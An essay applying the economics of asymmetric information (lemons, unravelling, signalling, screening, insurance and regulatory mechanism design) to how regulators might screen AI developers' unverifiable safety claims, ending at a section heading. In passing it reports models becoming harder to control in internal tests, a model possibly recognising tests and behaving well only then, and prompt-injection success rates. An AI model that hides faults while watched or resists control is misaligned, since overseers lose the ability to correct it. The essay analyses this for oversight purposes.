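# Screening AI developers' unverifiable safety claims with costly signals, tests and mechanism design

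## What does a developer know about safety that outsiders cannot check?

Economists call it asymmetric information when one side of a deal knows something important that the other side cannot see. The owner of a used car knows how it runs, and the buyer finds out after paying. A company that builds a frontier AI model, one of the most capable of its generation, has a similar advantage over regulators, insurers and customers. Its staff trained the system, saw where it failed and decided what to fix. The company also earns more if outsiders believe the model is safe, so its word alone is weak evidence. Autor (2004) credits the founding papers on such problems to George Akerlof, Michael Spence and Joseph Stiglitz, who shared the 2001 Nobel prize, in the MIT economics lecture *Private Information, Adverse Selection and Market Failure*. The remedies economists have since proposed, from warranties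 to menus of contracts, mostly work by getting good and bad sellers to behave differently.

AI companies keep much of what they know private. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives as examples their training data, the safety problems that came up during development and internal evaluation results. Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, add information that a government would want and often lacks: details of upcoming training runs, near misses, signs that a model can deceive people or help with weapons, and failures of the company's own risk procedures. Regulators may not even know that a system exists. According to *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026), they have no independent way to find out which models a company runs internally, what those models can do or what the company uses them for.

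Outsiders sometimes learn what a developer knows through leaks. In November 2026, employees of OpenAI and Anthropic told Axios that some unreleased models had become harder to control in internal tests, according to Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026). Outsiders can seldom discover such things themselves, partly because much of the testing still happens inside the companies that build the models (Kumari, *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*). When OpenAI introduced an older report on the problem, it imagined several people with a reason to ask: a user with sensitive documents to translate, a regulator tracing the cause of a crash, an academic without industry's computing resources, and a developer worried that its competitors will cut corners.

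### When can an outsider check a claim?

Developers make most of their safety claims in documents they write themselves. A system card accompanies a new model and describes the tests the company ran on it. Anthropic also publishes risk reports, in which it argues at length for an overall judgment of danger. Outsiders get evidence about some of the claims in these documents sooner than others.

Outsiders can check some safety claims on the day of release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 claims that the model did as well as its predecessor, or better, on every evaluation in the card of prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material the model reads. Anyone with access to the model can attack it and count the successes. The testing company Gray Swan does this across the industry. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*,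 citing TechCrunch, reports that in Gray Swan's results the probability of a successful injection across 15 attacks ranged from 2.3% for the best model to 94.3% for the worst, with Anthropic's models close behind the best. Outside figures do not match Anthropic's exactly, because Anthropic tested the model as an agent without the extra safeguards it applies in production, but outsiders would soon discover a grossly false claim of this kind.

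For other claims, evidence emerges only when something goes wrong. In July 2026 Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 repeated the company's assessment that an earlier model, Fable 5, posed very low alignment risk, which is roughly the risk that a model acts against its makers' intentions. On 1 September Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 put the risk of catastrophic harm at low rather than very low, citing greater uncertainty after disclosures of incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. To its credit, Anthropic made the correction itself, but it did so in response to events, and a regulator who had relied on the July wording would have learned of the change only afterwards. Incident-reporting laws also inform regulators only after an incident. New York's RAISE Act gives a developer 72 hours to report a critical safety incident and California's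 SB 53 gives it 15 days, according to *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*.

Some claims may never be checked by anyone. One of the main claims in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) reads "Unknown severe pervasive misalignment is very unlikely." Anthropic supports it with experience of its earlier models, experiments on deliberately adversarial training, an account of how it trained the models in question and its own alignment assessment. Outsiders have access to little of this evidence. Even with full access, they would struggle to check the claim, because it concerns a fault that nobody has found. A model might have a clean record because it lacks the fault, or because it recognises tests and behaves well during them, a possibility that Anthropic lists among the limitations of its argument. No observation would confirm the claim, though a disaster might refute it.

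The boundaries between these kinds of claim are not sharp. Anthropic states that it has found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak (a way round the safeguards) for Opus 5.5. An outsider could refute the implied reassurance by finding one, but could not confirm it by trying and failing, however many times. A claim can also move from one kind to another when outsiders gain access. In the Opus 5.5 card, Anthropic relies on internal measures to deny that AI has brought a sustained doubling in the pace of its development work. When the company made a related claim for a later model, the commentator thezvi could dispute it in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* because the testing organisation METR had just estimated the speed-up inside Anthropic at about 1.9 times and possibly as much as 3. New technology may make more claims checkable. Harack, Trager and colleagues conclude in *Verification for International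 AI Governance* that states cannot today verify one another's compliance with rules on data-centre computation, but that five years of serious effort could make it possible. Such verification would establish what a data centre had computed, but not that the resulting model was safe.

An unverifiable claim is a statement about safety that outsiders cannot confirm or refute when they must make a decision. This includes both claims that only an accident can test and claims that nothing can test, because a regulator deciding on a release cannot check either kind.

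### A regulator with nothing but the developer's word

A developer's type is what it privately knows about itself. In this invented example, there are two types, safe and unsafe. Either type earns 100 from release. A serious accident costs other people 1,000, and the developer pays none of it.

| | Safe developer | Unsafe developer |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings from release | 100 | 100 |
| Probability of a serious accident | 2% | 20% |
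| Expected harm to others | 20 | 200 |
| Value of release to society | +80 | −100 |

Half of developers are safe, and the regulator knows that share but not which developers are safe. If it approves everyone, society loses 10 per developer on average (half of 80, less half of 100). If it refuses everyone, the result is 0. A regulator that could tell developers apart would approve only the safe half, for an average gain of 40 per developer. Without that information, its best choice is to refuse everyone, so a scheme for sorting developers could add at most 40 per developer. The example assumes that each developer knows whether it is safe, although real developers can misjudge their own safety.

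Suppose the regulator asks each developer whether it is safe. A safe developer says "safe". An unsafe developer earns 100 if the regulator believes the same answer and nothing if it confesses, so it says "safe" too. Economists call such a statement cheap talk because the speaker can make it without losing anything or committing to anything. Half of the developers who call themselves safe are safe, the same share as before the regulator asked, so the regulator should still refuse them all. The two types of developer are pooling, which means that they make the same choice and nobody can tell them apart. Under separation, they would choose differently and reveal their types.

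Approval breaks even when the chance that a developer is safe reaches five in nine, or about 55.6%. By Bayes' rule, a track record of one release without an accident raises that chance only from 50% to 55.1%, just short of the threshold, because four in five unsafe developers would also have had no accident. An accident is far more informative, raising the chance that the developer is unsafe from 50% to 91%, but by then other people have suffered the loss of 1,000.

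### The market for lemons

The regulator's refusal has a well-known counterpart in markets. Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, assumed that the quality of used cars is spread evenly from 0 to 2, that each owner knows his car's quality and values the car at that figure, and that buyers value every car at one and a half times as much. If buyers also knew each car's quality, every car could be sold at a price that benefits both sides. But buyers see only the price. At a price p, only owners who value their cars at less than p will sell, so the average quality on offer is p/2, and buyers value an average car on offer at only three quarters of p. Buyers would overpay on average at any price, so no car is sold.

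In other cases, some or all trade survives. In a simpler example from Autor, a good car is worth $2,000 to a buyer and a bad one (a "lemon") $1,000, while their owners would sell for $1,600 and $800. If 40% of cars are lemons, buyers will pay up to $1,600 for a car picked at random, so every owner can sell. If half are lemons, buyers will pay at most $1,500, so the owners of good cars withdraw and only lemons remain on sale. The running example has a similar threshold. If 60% of developers are safe, the regulator would approve everyone, including the unsafe ones, for an average gain of 8, but if only half are safe, it approves nobody.

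Akerlof concluded that cheats do more harm than what they take from their victims, because they also drive out honest business. The same applies to AI developers, since society loses 80 each time the regulator turns away a safe one that has done nothing wrong. Akerlof also noticed that where buyers judge by the average, the reward for quality goes mostly to the group rather than to the seller who provided it. A developer that spends heavily on safety it cannot demonstrate is in the same position, because it improves its competitors' reputation about as much as its own.

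The AI case is worse than the car market in one respect. A suspicious car buyer can walk away, which at least limits the damage, but the loss of 1,000 in the running example falls on people who may never have bought anything from the developer. If customers like the product and no regulator stops them, both types of developer release, sales are high, and society loses 10 per developer.

### If proof were free

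Two papers from 1981 reach nearly the opposite conclusion from Akerlof's. Suppose that a seller may stay silent but may not lie, because anyone can check his statements afterwards at no cost and hold him to them. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, gives the example of a box that could hold from 0 to 100 apples. If the seller knows the count but leaves the box unlabelled, the buyer should conclude that it is empty, since a seller with three apples could have written "at least three" and charged more. Likewise, the buyer should take a label of "at least six" to mean exactly six. Because the buyer assumes the worst about whatever the seller leaves open, the seller does best to state the full number. Economists call this unravelling. The best sellers disclose first, which makes silence look worse, so the next best disclose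 too, until only the very worst seller has nothing to gain by disclosing.

Autor shows the process in rounds, using paintings worth between $0 and $100,000 to their owners and 50% more to buyers. Appraisal is free, but at first only owners of paintings worth $75,000 or more are assumed to get one. Buyers will then pay $56,250 for a painting without an appraisal. Every owner whose painting is worth more than that now wants an appraisal, so the price of the paintings still without one drops to about $42,000. The process continues down to the painting worth nothing.

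Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, gives a short proof for what he calls persuasion games, and he names a regulated firm facing its regulator as one of them. Write θ for quality, x for the facts that the seller holds and r(x) for what he chooses to report. The seller could always report everything, so he never picks a report that leaves the buyer with a lower estimate than the full facts would:

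E[θ | x] ≤ E[θ | r(x)] for every x.

But a rational buyer's estimates are right on average, so across all possible facts both sides of the inequality have the same mean, the average quality E[θ]. Since one side is never smaller than the other, the two must be equal in every case. The report therefore hides nothing that bears on the purchase. This result holds because the buyer assumes that anything missing is bad, an attitude Milgrom calls extreme scepticism.

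Grossman's result does not depend on competition or on customers' experience with the seller. His seller is a monopolist with a new product, whose customers have never dealt with him and never will again. If the result applied to AI, every safe developer in the running example would prove its safety, the regulator would refuse everyone else, and society would get its 40 per developer without penalties or a law compelling disclosure. Autor describes the two principles as roughly inverses of each other, distinguished by whether a credible means of disclosure exists and what it costs.

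### Where the argument breaks down for AI safety

Developers often cannot prove their most important safety claims, and providing proof is not free even when it exists. Even a modest cost weakens the inference that anyone who stays silent has something to hide. In Autor's example, a $5,000 appraisal is worthwhile only for paintings worth at least $10,000 to their owners, and the rest do not sell. For an AI developer, disclosing evidence can also mean exposing secrets. *International AI Safety Report 2026* acknowledges that companies have legitimate reasons to withhold information about training data, including intellectual property, competitive advantage and model security. Silence is therefore weaker evidence that a developer is unsafe, since a safe developer may also stay silent to protect its secrets.

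Grossman distinguishes claims that a third party can verify from claims that nobody can. A seller can state the weight of a diamond and anyone can weigh it. A doctor who says he is the best ulcer doctor in the world has told the patient nothing verifiable, because nobody has settled what "best" means. Some statements in system cards are close to the doctor's. A finding that a model stays below a danger threshold depends on where the developer sets the threshold, and Anthropic says in its August report that it had updated two of them, for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons. thezvi complains that nobody outside the company knows what score on the next model's biological tests would have counted as crossing the threshold. For quality that is too hard to describe or verify, Grossman proposes a warranty against an event that everyone can see, such as a breakdown.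 He concludes that the lemons problem returns if no warranty or similar device is available.

The proof also assumes that the audience can tell when something is missing. Milgrom acknowledges that this is a strong assumption, because it means the buyer can in effect verify the statement "I have reported everything I know." The apple buyer knows that there is a box and that the seller has counted the apples in it. But a regulator who does not know that a model exists, or that a company ran a certain test on it, cannot draw a conclusion from the company's silence.

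The audience also cannot always be sure that the developer has conclusive test results. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* examines a seller whose tests are sometimes inconclusive. The seller announces good results and withholds bad ones. Because silence could also mean that a test was inconclusive, buyers think better of a poor product than they should. In the running example, suppose that a safe developer can obtain conclusive proof only 60% of the time. Only 29% of silent developers are then safe, far below the 55.6% that approval requires, so the regulator refuses them all, including the safe ones without proof. Society gets 24 per developer instead of 40. If 90% of developers are safe, however, 78% of the silent ones are safe. The regulator then does better to approve them all, so unsafe developers can win approval by staying silent.

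Buyers also have limited attention. In a variant of Milgrom's model, the buyer can absorb only some of the seller's data, and in one equilibrium the seller always reports the most favourable items. A regulator with a small staff may face a similar problem when reading a system card hundreds of pages long. *When Life Gives You AI* (2026), a study of AI markets in which buyers cannot see quality, applies the point to model cards and benchmark results, which a supplier can select to flatter the product. It also notes that unravelling is often incomplete in practice. With nutrition labels, for instance, makers of good products disclose voluntarily but makers of bad ones often do not, and mandatory labels shift demand by making the bad attributes visible.

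Law can fix some of these failures more fully than others. A duty to register models and report every test would deal with much of the silence that outsiders cannot detect and some of the selective reporting. But even if a developer complies with every disclosure rule, a regulator may still be unable to tell whether its model is severely misaligned, because disclosure cannot create proof where none exists. Mandatory disclosure therefore helps most with claims that somebody could have checked anyway.

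### Getting the types to choose differently

When outsiders cannot verify a developer's claims, they can only learn from what the developer does. A mechanism is a set of rules, announced in advance, that ties permissions and payments to what a developer says, does or scores. A rule that lets anyone who says "safe" release a model is a mechanism, but it is useless. Better mechanisms can include deposits, fees, tests and audits.

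Economists distinguish signalling from screening by who moves first. In signalling, the informed party moves first, taking a costly action to show its type. Milgrom cites Spence's account of higher education, in which talented workers buy more schooling than others to show that they are talented. In screening, the uninformed party moves first, offering options that lead different types to choose differently. For example, when an insurer offers several policies, the customers most likely to suffer a loss choose the fullest cover.

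A mechanism can separate the types only if it meets two conditions. Incentive compatibility requires that no type gains by choosing the option meant for another type. The useless rule above fails this condition because the unsafe developer gets 100 from the answer meant for safe developers and 0 from its own. The participation constraint requires that each type do at least as well inside the mechanism as outside it. If release requires a permit, a developer that stays out earns 0, so it will accept any rule that gives it more than 0. If it can release without a permit, it earns 100 outside, so even a safe developer will join only if the mechanism gives it at least 100.

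## Who pays when developers must be given a reason to tell the truth?

A regulator can combine permits, fees, forms, tests and appeals in too many ways to check each one for incentive compatibility and participation. It does not have to check them all, because of a theorem called the revelation principle. The regulator can match the outcome of any such combination by asking each developer for its type and attaching one option to each answer, chosen so that no developer gains by lying.

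Several economists found the theorem independently around the end of the 1970s. Myerson (2007), in *Perspectives on Mechanism Design in Economic Theory*, proves it by imagining a trustworthy mediator, and the proof carries over easily to a regulator. Suppose that safe and unsafe developers have each settled on the behaviour that serves them best in a licensing process. The regulator then adds a clerk who asks each developer in confidence whether it is safe, and goes through the process exactly as a developer of the type it reports would have, including telling any lies. A developer that answers the clerk truthfully gets the same result as before. An unsafe developer that lies to the clerk gets what safe developers get, but it could already have had that by copying them in the original process and chose not to, so it cannot gain by lying to the clerk.

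The theorem is most useful for ruling things out. If no pair of options gives both types a reason to be honest, no more elaborate process will. Even when honesty is achievable, it can require giving up some worthwhile deals, as Myerson's example of a sale shows. An object is worth $0 or $80 to its seller and $100 or $20 to a buyer, with even odds in each case, and neither knows the other's figure. Suppose a mediator asks both for their values and sets a price halfway between them whenever the buyer's is higher. A seller who values the object at $0 expects to make $30 by admitting it and $45 by claiming $80, so he lies. The best plan that treats both sides alike and keeps them honest makes lying less attractive by cancelling one sale in six when only one side is eager to trade, meaning a seller at $0 or a buyer at $100. As a result, a deal that would have benefited both people fails to happen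 one time in twelve.

Suppose the regulator offers two options, A meant for safe developers and B meant for unsafe ones. Let u_S(A) be what option A is worth to a safe developer and u_U(A) what it is worth to an unsafe one, with u_S(B) and u_U(B) defined the same way. If release requires a permit, staying out is worth 0 to both types. The regulator must then satisfy four constraints.

| Constraint | Meaning |
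|---|---|
| u_S(A) ≥ u_S(B) | A safe developer does not gain by calling itself unsafe |
| u_U(B) ≥ u_U(A) | An unsafe developer does not gain by calling itself safe |
| u_S(A) ≥ 0 | A safe developer does at least as well as by staying out |
| u_U(B) ≥ 0 | An unsafe developer does at least as well as by staying out |

*Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (Singh, Rodemann and colleagues, 2026) sets up AI regulation in much the same way. The regulator charges an entry fee and offers licences whose value depends on how the provider's system performs. A non-compliant provider must not be able to expect to recover the fee with any licence, and every compliant provider must have at least one licence that more than repays it. Option B in this scheme is to stay out of the market.

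### When both types want the same thing

If a safe and an unsafe developer value every option equally, we can drop the subscripts. The first constraint becomes u(A) ≥ u(B) and the second becomes u(B) ≥ u(A). Both can hold only if u(A) = u(B), so each developer is indifferent between the two options. A longer menu does not help, because both types rank the options in the same order and any option either picks must tie for first place. Lotteries do not help either, as long as both types value them equally too.

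In theory, a regulator can separate safe developers from unsafe ones by making both indifferent between claiming to be unsafe and releasing. In the running example, it could pay 100 to any developer that says it is unsafe and stays out of the market. Safe and unsafe developers would then earn 100 either way, so neither would have a reason to lie. If the payment is only a transfer, society gets the full 40 per developer. But nobody should rely on this scheme, because it works only when the payment is exactly 100. At 101 every developer says it is unsafe, including the safe ones, and at 99 none does.

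This matters more for AI than for many textbook markets, such as insurance, where customers with different risks already want different policies. Because developers in the running example do not pay for accidents, unsafe developers are willing to release, and permission to release is worth the same to safe and unsafe developers. The regulator therefore cannot use a difference in their preferences to sort them. Real developers care somewhat about accidents, because they would lose customers and some of their staff care about the victims, but the resulting differences in preferences may be small compared with the earnings from a release.

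A regulator can make release worth more to a safe developer than to an unsafe one. If developers had to pay for a tenth of the harm, release would be worth 98 to a safe developer and 80 to an unsafe one. A test that unsafe systems fail more often would also create a gap, as would requiring safety work that a careful developer has mostly done already and a careless one must start from scratch.

### Why the difference has to be consistent

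Each unit of the required work, which we call a burden, costs a safe developer 1 and an unsafe developer 2.5. For simplicity, we assume that the work makes no system safer and earns nobody any money. An option consists of b units of burden and a value v, which covers everything that both types value equally, such as the permit and any payments. The option is worth v − b to a safe developer and v − 2.5b to an unsafe one.

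On a graph with burden on the horizontal axis and v on the vertical axis, the options that a safe developer finds equally good lie on a line with a slope of 1, because it wants one more unit of value for each extra unit of burden. For an unsafe developer, the slope is 2.5. A line for one type can cross a line for the other only once, so economists call this the single-crossing condition. It means that, at any level of burden, an unsafe developer needs more value than a safe one to accept the same increase.

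The condition also settles which type must carry more of the burden. The two incentive constraints are now

v_A − b_A ≥ v_B − b_B and v_B − 2.5b_B ≥ v_A − 2.5b_A.

Adding the inequalities cancels the values and leaves 1.5b_A ≥ 1.5b_B, so whatever the fees or payments, the option for safe developers must impose at least as large a burden as the option for unsafe ones.

A regulator cannot make use of a firm's private information when the prices it would like to set give the firm a reason to lie. Armstrong and Sappington's *Toward a Synthesis of Models of Regulatory Policy Design with Limited Information* describes a monopolist that knows the demand for its product and a regulator that does not. If each extra unit costs less to make than the one before, the ideal price is lower when demand is high. But the firm will report demand honestly only if the price for high demand is at least as high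 as the price for low demand. The regulator therefore sets one price for both cases.

Something similar could happen with AI rules. Suppose the required work is mostly paperwork, and unsafe developers are more often large companies whose legal departments can produce it cheaply. Each unit of paperwork then costs safe developers more, so they drop out before the unsafe ones as the burden rises. A regulator that raised the burden to sort developers better would make matters worse.

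### The safe developer carries the burden

If each unit of burden costs a safe developer 1 and an unsafe developer 2.5, the regulator can separate the two types by attaching 40 units to the permit. An unsafe developer that takes a permit with b units gets 100 − 2.5b, which falls to zero at 40, so it stays out. (At exactly 40 it is indifferent, and the example follows the usual convention that an indifferent developer does what the regulator intended. A regulator worried about the tie could require 41.) The same permit costs a safe developer 40 and leaves it with 60, so it still applies.

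Safe developers bear the whole burden of separating the two types. With full information, the regulator would have let them release with no burden at all. Economists call such a departure from what would be best if everyone's type were known a distortion. The regulator distorts the safe developers' option because unsafe developers would otherwise want it. It has no reason to distort the unsafe developers' option, which is not to release, because nobody else wants it. Armstrong and Sappington prove more generally that if one type is not tempted by the option meant for another, the regulator can leave that option at its full-information level.

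Society gains 80 from a safe developer's release but loses 40 of that to the burden. Half of developers are safe, so the average net gain is 20 per developer. This is better than refusing everyone, but only half of what a fully informed regulator could achieve. The next section covers how much a costly signal must waste in general.

A burden just short of 40 units is worse than no burden. At 39 units, an unsafe developer spends 97.5 and still makes a profit of 2.5, so it applies. Society gains 41 from each safe developer and loses 197.5 on each unsafe one, an average loss of about 78. Approving everyone without any burden leads to an average loss of only 10.

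Separation is also worthwhile only if it yields more than approving everyone. If a share s of developers is safe, separation yields 40s per developer, and approving everyone yields 80s − 100(1 − s), or 180s − 100. The two are equal at s = 5/7, about 71%.

| Share of safe developers | Refuse everyone | Approve everyone | Permit with 40 units of burden |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | −10 | 20 |
| 60% | 0 | 8 | 24 |
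| 5/7 | 0 | 28.6 | 28.6 |
| 80% | 0 | 44 | 32 |
| 95% | 0 | 71 | 38 |

Each safe developer's burden stays the same however rare unsafe developers become, because it has to be large enough to deter any one of them. If 95% of developers are safe, 19 safe developers spend 40 each, or 760 in total, to keep out one unsafe developer whose release would have cost society 100. It makes more sense to accept the occasional bad release. That conclusion depends heavily on the size of the accident. If an accident cost 10,000 instead of 1,000, even a safe developer's expected harm would be 200, twice what it earns, and the regulator should approve nobody.

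A regulator also has to impose the burden it announced, even when it knows that only safe developers have applied. Waiving the burden at that point would save each applicant 40 with no apparent downside, but if developers expect the waiver, the unsafe ones will apply too. The trustworthy mediator in Myerson's proof follows the announced plan even after learning the participants' private information. A real agency may find that difficult when it is under pressure from companies it now believes to be safe.

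### Low-risk customers with too little insurance

The classic example of good types being worse off because bad types exist comes from insurance. *Equilibrium in Competitive Insurance Markets* (Rothschild and Stiglitz, 1976) studies customers who differ only in how likely they are to have an accident. The customers know their own risk, but the insurers do not. Any insurer can enter the market, so competition pushes each premium down to the expected cost of the claims.

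In an invented example, a customer has 100 and would lose 64 in an accident. His satisfaction is the square root of his wealth, which makes him averse to risk. The chance of an accident is 50% for high-risk customers and 25% for low-risk ones. High-risk customers buy full cover for 32 and have 68 left whatever happens. Low-risk customers would like full cover at their fair price of 16, but high-risk customers would buy that policy too and the insurer would lose money. At the low-risk rate, insurers can therefore sell only a policy small enough that high-risk customers prefer full cover at 32. This smaller policy covers about 10.5 of the 64 and is worth about 1 to a low-risk customer, compared with 3 for full cover at 16.

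High-risk customers get the same policy they would get if there were no low-risk customers. Rothschild and Stiglitz therefore call the harm to low-risk customers "completely dissipative", since nobody receives what low-risk customers lose. If high-risk customers admitted their risk, low-risk customers would be better off and nobody would be worse off. The 40 that each safe developer spends in the running example is lost in the same way, since unsafe developers get 0 with or without it.

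Insurance also has a counterpart to the 5/7 threshold. Suppose that only 10% of customers are high-risk. An average claim then costs 17.6, so an insurer could sell everyone full cover for 17.7 and make a profit. Both groups would prefer this to their separate policies and would switch. But the new policy would not last either, because a rival could offer slightly less cover at a lower price, attract only the low-risk customers, and leave the first insurer with the high-risk ones. Rothschild and Stiglitz conclude that such a market may have no equilibrium. A single regulator has no rival to lure safe developers away, so if approving everyone is the better policy, it can adopt that policy and keep it.

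The running example assumes that developers know whether they are safe, but Rothschild and Stiglitz show that a theory of this kind can work with a weaker assumption. Customers in their model can be wrong about their own risk, as long as their estimates are right on average. Among those who think their chance of an accident is 25%, a quarter should have one. AI developers may not meet even this standard. An unsafe developer that believes it is safe will expect the burden to cost it 40, so it will apply. If developers' mistakes are mostly optimistic, the regulator will admit more unsafe developers than it planned for.

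### Paying the unsafe to stay away

Rothschild and Stiglitz found that insurers can sometimes make both low-risk and high-risk customers better off by offering two policies and using the profit from one to cover the losses on the other. Low-risk customers pay a little more than their claims cost, and the extra money improves the high-risk policy. High-risk customers are then less tempted to switch to the low-risk policy, so the insurer can offer low-risk customers more cover. *Endogenous Insolvency in the Rothschild–Stiglitz Model* calls the best arrangement of this kind the Miyazaki–Wilson–Spence allocation.

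The same approach works for developers. Suppose that 80% are safe. The regulator charges 10 for a permit, pays 40 to each developer that admits to being unsafe and stays out, and cuts the burden to 20 units. Four permit fees cover each payment. An unsafe developer gets 40 whether it admits to being unsafe or takes the permit (100, less the fee of 10 and a burden that costs it 50). A safe developer keeps 70, up from 60. Society gets 48 per developer, compared with 32 under plain separation and 44 from approving everyone. Separating the types can therefore be the better policy even above the 5/7 threshold, if the regulator can move money between them.

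Larger payments would reduce the burden further, but they would also bring the scheme closer to the point where both types are indifferent and it is useless. Safe developers gain only if they make up more than 60% of all developers. If half are safe, each safe developer pays 1 in fees for every 1 that an unsafe one receives, but saves only 0.8 in burden. Rothschild and Stiglitz reach a similar result for insurance, where the subsidy stops helping low-risk customers once enough of the market is high-risk.

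Paying developers not to release unsafe models would attract people who never had a model worth releasing. The regulator could instead reward candor with permissions, for instance by letting a developer that admits doubts about its system's safety release it to a small group of users. Only a company with a real product would value that permission. The limited release would still expose those users to some risk, which the regulator would have to count as a drawback.

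### When the state pays for safety work

When the state pays, developers want to look worse than they are, whereas in the cases so far they wanted to look better. If a government funds safety research at AI companies, or compensates them for extra testing, it probably won't know what the work costs. A company that can do the work cheaply then has a strong incentive to say that it is expensive.

Baron and Myerson (1982), in *Regulating a Monopolist with Unknown Costs*, solved the general problem for a monopolist that reports its own costs. Their regulator sets prices and subsidies based on the report so that the firm never makes a loss and never gains by misreporting. Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole developed a related model in 1986 in which the regulator can see production costs but not the firm's effort to keep them down. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2014) described their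 solution as a clever set of production contracts when it awarded Tirole the Nobel prize.

Suppose that q units of safety work bring the public a benefit of 12q − q²/2, so the next unit is worth 12 − q. The work costs a developer either 2 or 4 per unit, with equal odds, and the regulator counts every payment as a full cost. If the regulator knew the developer's cost, it would buy units until the next one was worth no more than it cost. It would buy 10 units from a low-cost developer for 20 and 8 units from a high-cost developer for 32, just enough to cover each developer's expense.

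Those contracts fail if the regulator has to ask developers what their costs are. A low-cost developer that claims high costs supplies 8 units, receives 32, spends 16 and keeps the other 16. In general, if the regulator asks high-cost developers for h units and covers their cost of 4h, a low-cost developer can make 2h by claiming high costs. So the regulator must let it make at least 2h for telling the truth. Economists call this gain an information rent, and the developer keeps it only because the regulator cannot see its costs.

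The regulator can reduce the rent by buying less from high-cost developers. It chooses h to maximise

½(50 − 2h) + ½(8h − h²/2),

where 50 is the public's net gain from a low-cost developer before the rent. One unit less lowers the rent by 2. It also gives up work whose value exceeds its cost by 8 − h. With both types equally likely, the regulator should cut until these are equal, at h = 6.

| | Low-cost developer | High-cost developer |
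|---|---|---|
| Work with full information | 10 units for 20 | 8 units for 32 |
| Work when only the developer knows its cost | 10 units for 32 | 6 units for 24 |
| Information rent | 12 | 0 |

The low-cost developer now makes 12 whether it tells the truth or lies. A high-cost developer that pretended to have low costs would spend 40 on the work and be paid 32. The regulator nets 34 on average. It would have netted 33 if it had kept buying 8 units from high-cost developers, and 41 if it had known everyone's costs.

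As in the permit example, the distortion falls on the type that others want to imitate, but here that is the weaker, high-cost type. High-cost developers do 6 units of work when 8 would be best, so the public gets too little safety from them. Low-cost developers do the right amount and are paid too much for it. Unsafe developers in the permit example earned no rent because the regulator was willing to let them stay out with nothing. If they could have released without a permit, the regulator would have had to give them 100 each not to release. A rent can also arise when a regulator sorts applicants with statistical tests instead of contracts. *Instance-Adaptive Hypothesis Tests with Heterogeneous Agents* (2025) shows that a menu of tests that separates applicants must leave the better ones with a surplus, since otherwise they would take the test meant for the worst.

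The size of the distortion depends on the share of developers with low costs and on how much the regulator minds paying rent. If three in four developers had low costs, the regulator would buy only 2 units from a high-cost developer. At four in five or more it would buy none, since the rent it saved would be worth more than the work it lost. A regulator that did not mind enriching developers would leave the high-cost ones at 8 units and pay the rent of 16. To work out any of these figures, the regulator must know how common each type is, as it did for the 5/7 threshold. Guo and Shmaya (2025) study the same monopoly problem for a regulator that lacks this knowledge and wants a policy that works fairly well in all circumstances.

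In one case the regulator need not pay a rent. Armstrong and Sappington consider firms for which cheap production requires a large initial outlay. Suppose the developer with a unit cost of 2 must spend 18 on testing equipment, and the developer with a unit cost of 4 spends nothing. The regulator offers 38 for 10 units and 32 for 8, which covers each type's costs exactly. If the developer with the equipment claims to have high unit costs, it must also hide its spending on the equipment, and it loses 2. The other developer would also lose 2 by lying. The ideal contracts therefore work, without distortion or rent, as long as the outlay is between 16 and 20. With a smaller outlay, the developer with low unit costs again has an overall cost advantage, and can gain by hiding it.

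### Small developers under a fixed burden

In the contract example, the regulator sometimes does best to buy nothing from high-cost developers, even though their work is worth more than it costs. *Regulating a monopolist with uncertain costs without transfers* (Amador and Bagwell, 2022) finds that exclusion can also be the best policy when the regulator cannot pay the firm or charge it. The paper gives conditions under which the regulator should simply cap the price, and shows that in some cases the best cap is low enough to drive out the firms with the highest costs. Under a fixed burden, the excluded firms may be safe but small developers.

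A fixed burden of 40 units is right for a developer that earns 100, but it can screen developers of other sizes wrongly. Suppose a safe developer is 30% of that size, earning 30 from release and imposing an expected harm of 6. Society would gain 24 from the release, but the developer stays out because it would have to spend 40 to earn 30. A large unsafe developer that earns 250 would spend 100 on the same burden and keep 150, so it would release even though it should not.

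A burden proportional to earnings would fix both mistakes. Twelve units would deter an unsafe developer that earns 30, and a safe developer of that size could bear them and keep 18. Deterring the larger unsafe developer would take 100 units. But the regulator would then have to know how much each release will earn, which developers also know better than it does. A large company could understate its forecasts, or split one product among several subsidiaries so that each qualified for the lighter burden.

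Permit fees raise the same difficulty. A fee transfers money without wasting it, and it reduces what an unsafe developer gains by passing as safe. If every release earned exactly 100, the regulator could charge a fee of 90 and deter unsafe developers with only 4 units of burden. But the fee would shut out every safe developer that earned less than 90. An unsafe developer that earned 110 would pay the fee, carry the burden and still make 10.

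A developer's size can also affect its cost per unit of burden. A large developer spreads the salaries of its compliance staff over many products, whereas a small one may have to hire consultants. If that raises a small safe developer's cost to 2.5 per unit, the regulator can't distinguish it from an unsafe one, and 40 units will deter it just as effectively. A rule that separates safe from unsafe large companies may therefore sort smaller ones by size instead.

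## When does a costly signal reveal safety, and how much does it waste?

In the permit scheme, the regulator chose the burden and developers decided whether to accept it. A developer can also take on a burden voluntarily, hoping to convince outsiders that its safety claims are true. In his 1973 paper *Job Market Signaling*, Michael Spence worked out when observers should believe such a signal, using the example of workers who go to school to impress employers.

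In Spence's example, some workers are worth 1 to an employer and others 2, and employers cannot tell which is which when they hire. Schooling teaches nothing useful. An amount y of schooling costs the less productive workers y and the more productive ones y/2. Suppose employers believe that anyone with at least y* of schooling is worth 2 and everyone else is worth 1, and they pay accordingly. No worker has a reason to choose any amount except 0 or y*. A less productive worker gets 1 without schooling and 2 − y* with it, so he skips it if y* is more than 1. A more productive worker gets 1 without schooling and 2 − y*/2 with it, so she enrols if y* is less than 2. For any y* between 1 and 2, only the more productive workers enrol, so employers find that their belief was correct.

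Schooling shows employers which workers are productive without making anyone more productive. Signalling can even leave everyone worse off. If more than half of workers are productive, employers who ignored schooling would pay everyone more than 1.5. With signalling, the productive workers keep less than 1.5 after paying for school, and the others get 1.

### Cost alone reveals nothing

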